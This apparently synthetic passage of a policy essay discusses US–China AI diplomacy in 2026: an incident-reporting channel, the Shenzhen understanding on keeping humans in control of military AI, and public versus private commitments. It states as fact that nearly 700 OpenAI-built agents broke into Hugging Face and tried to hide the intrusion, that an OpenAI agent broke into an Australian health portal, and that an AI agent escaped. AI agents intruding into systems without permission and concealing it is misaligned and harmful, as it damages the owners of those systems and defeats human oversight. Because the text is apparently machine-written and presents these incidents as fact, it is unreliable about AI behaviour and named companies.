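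A Chinese description of the agenda is more detailed. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, said Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and left specific questions for November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* lists three. First, the two sides should agree on what counts as a major risk. Second, they should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one. Third, they should bring other countries into the discussion. Yuyuan Tantian insists that the reporting system cannot remain a verbal promise.

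There have been plenty of incidents to report. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide the break-in. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health portal. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo said the channel would likely be used when an agent from one country enters websites in the other without permission. But each government would first have to make its own companies report such events, and then agree with the other on how serious an event must be to be reported through it.

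A government that had launched a deliberate attack could also use the channel to call it an accident, so the channel's value depends on timing. Suppose an American AI agent shuts down a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and Washington would certainly call after an accident. If Washington calls only after Beijing complains, which it would also do 80 percent of the time after an attack, Beijing's estimate that it was an accident rises only to 56 percent. If Washington calls before Beijing knows where the shutdown came from, which it might do 10 percent of the time after an attack, the estimate rises to 91 percent. An early warning is more credible because it reveals something the caller could have hidden.

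Reporting accidents would help prevent a war that neither side wanted. It would do less to slow a race, since both governments could report every accident promptly and still build as fast as they could. Regular reports might still make each side's fear of the technology more credible to the other, which matters a good deal in the RAND model.

### What happened in November

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, a few hours before they repeated the 1985 sentence with Putin. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out "major military actions" on its own. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations".

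According to VOA, no written statement from the meeting mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both Bessent's version and that of the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This aim is broader, and it is Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two men. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would check.

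All three governments published the nuclear declaration of the same day in nearly identical words. The versions differ mainly in the order of the countries' names. So Washington and Beijing can agree on a text when they want to, but they did not produce one for AI.

Other events around the meeting suggested the opposite. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Trump told the other Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Asked about the race, Bessent said that America was ahead and "must stay ahead". He thought the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, and he may be right, because keeping a person in charge of a missile launch does not slow anyone's research.

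United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the two governments had confirmed the next formal round for 27 November. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggested in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the round cover what developers must do before they release a system. It is unconfirmed whether the meeting took place on the 27th.

The table compares the moves by the five conditions and by what they cost.

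| Move | Reached both leaderships, visibly | Plainness | Authority | Repetition | Cost to those making it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Little sign of it | Clear about a ban | None over any government | Follows similar appeals in 2023 | Very low |
| Amodei's essay and the replies | Partly, since Beijing replied through a spokesman | Clear about evaluators, vague about pace | Companies only | Two rivals endorsed it | Low, except for admitting evaluators |
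| Company pauses | Widely reported | Clear about stopping, but not an offer | Companies only | Several within two months | Lost time and sales |
| White House accord | Public, but meant for Americans | Vague about the pace of AI | The president and six companies | A single event so far | Low, as nobody can enforce it |
| US–China dialogue | Yes | Clear about talking, unclear about the subject | Both governments | One session in September, another planned | Low so far |
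| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Yes, in person | Unclear about "major" actions | Two presidents, but nothing in writing | Bessent repeats it, Beijing puts it differently | None yet |

No move does well in every column. The moves with the most authority have required the least sacrifice, and the companies that made the moves requiring the most were not offering anything to China.

### When to talk in private

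Two delegations meeting face to face can have common knowledge without an audience, and privacy can help them speak candidly. In private, a negotiator can admit that his own country's models frighten him. If he said so on television, his opponents at home might call it weakness and his rival might call it a trick.

Private talks are also better for sharing details that could help an attacker, such as how an AI agent escaped. Triolo thought the incident channel would last only if both sides protected sensitive information. Even then, each side has reason to be careful. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials may now say less, since they can read that report in the South China Morning Post.

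Public commitments are better when other people have to act on them. A company will not slow down because of an understanding it has never heard of, and legislators cannot hold a president to a promise he made privately to someone else. A public promise is also somewhat harder for a leader to break, since breaking it would embarrass him. Public and private commitments can work together. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised Khrushchev that he would remove American missiles from Turkey, a concession that would have been too politically damaging to make openly.

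The understanding in Shenzhen gets little from either method. The leaders reached it in private and one side announced it alone, so Beijing did not have to endorse the wording and Washington can't easily change it. It also depends heavily on the two leaders themselves. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office, and his successor will not have been present when the understanding was reached.
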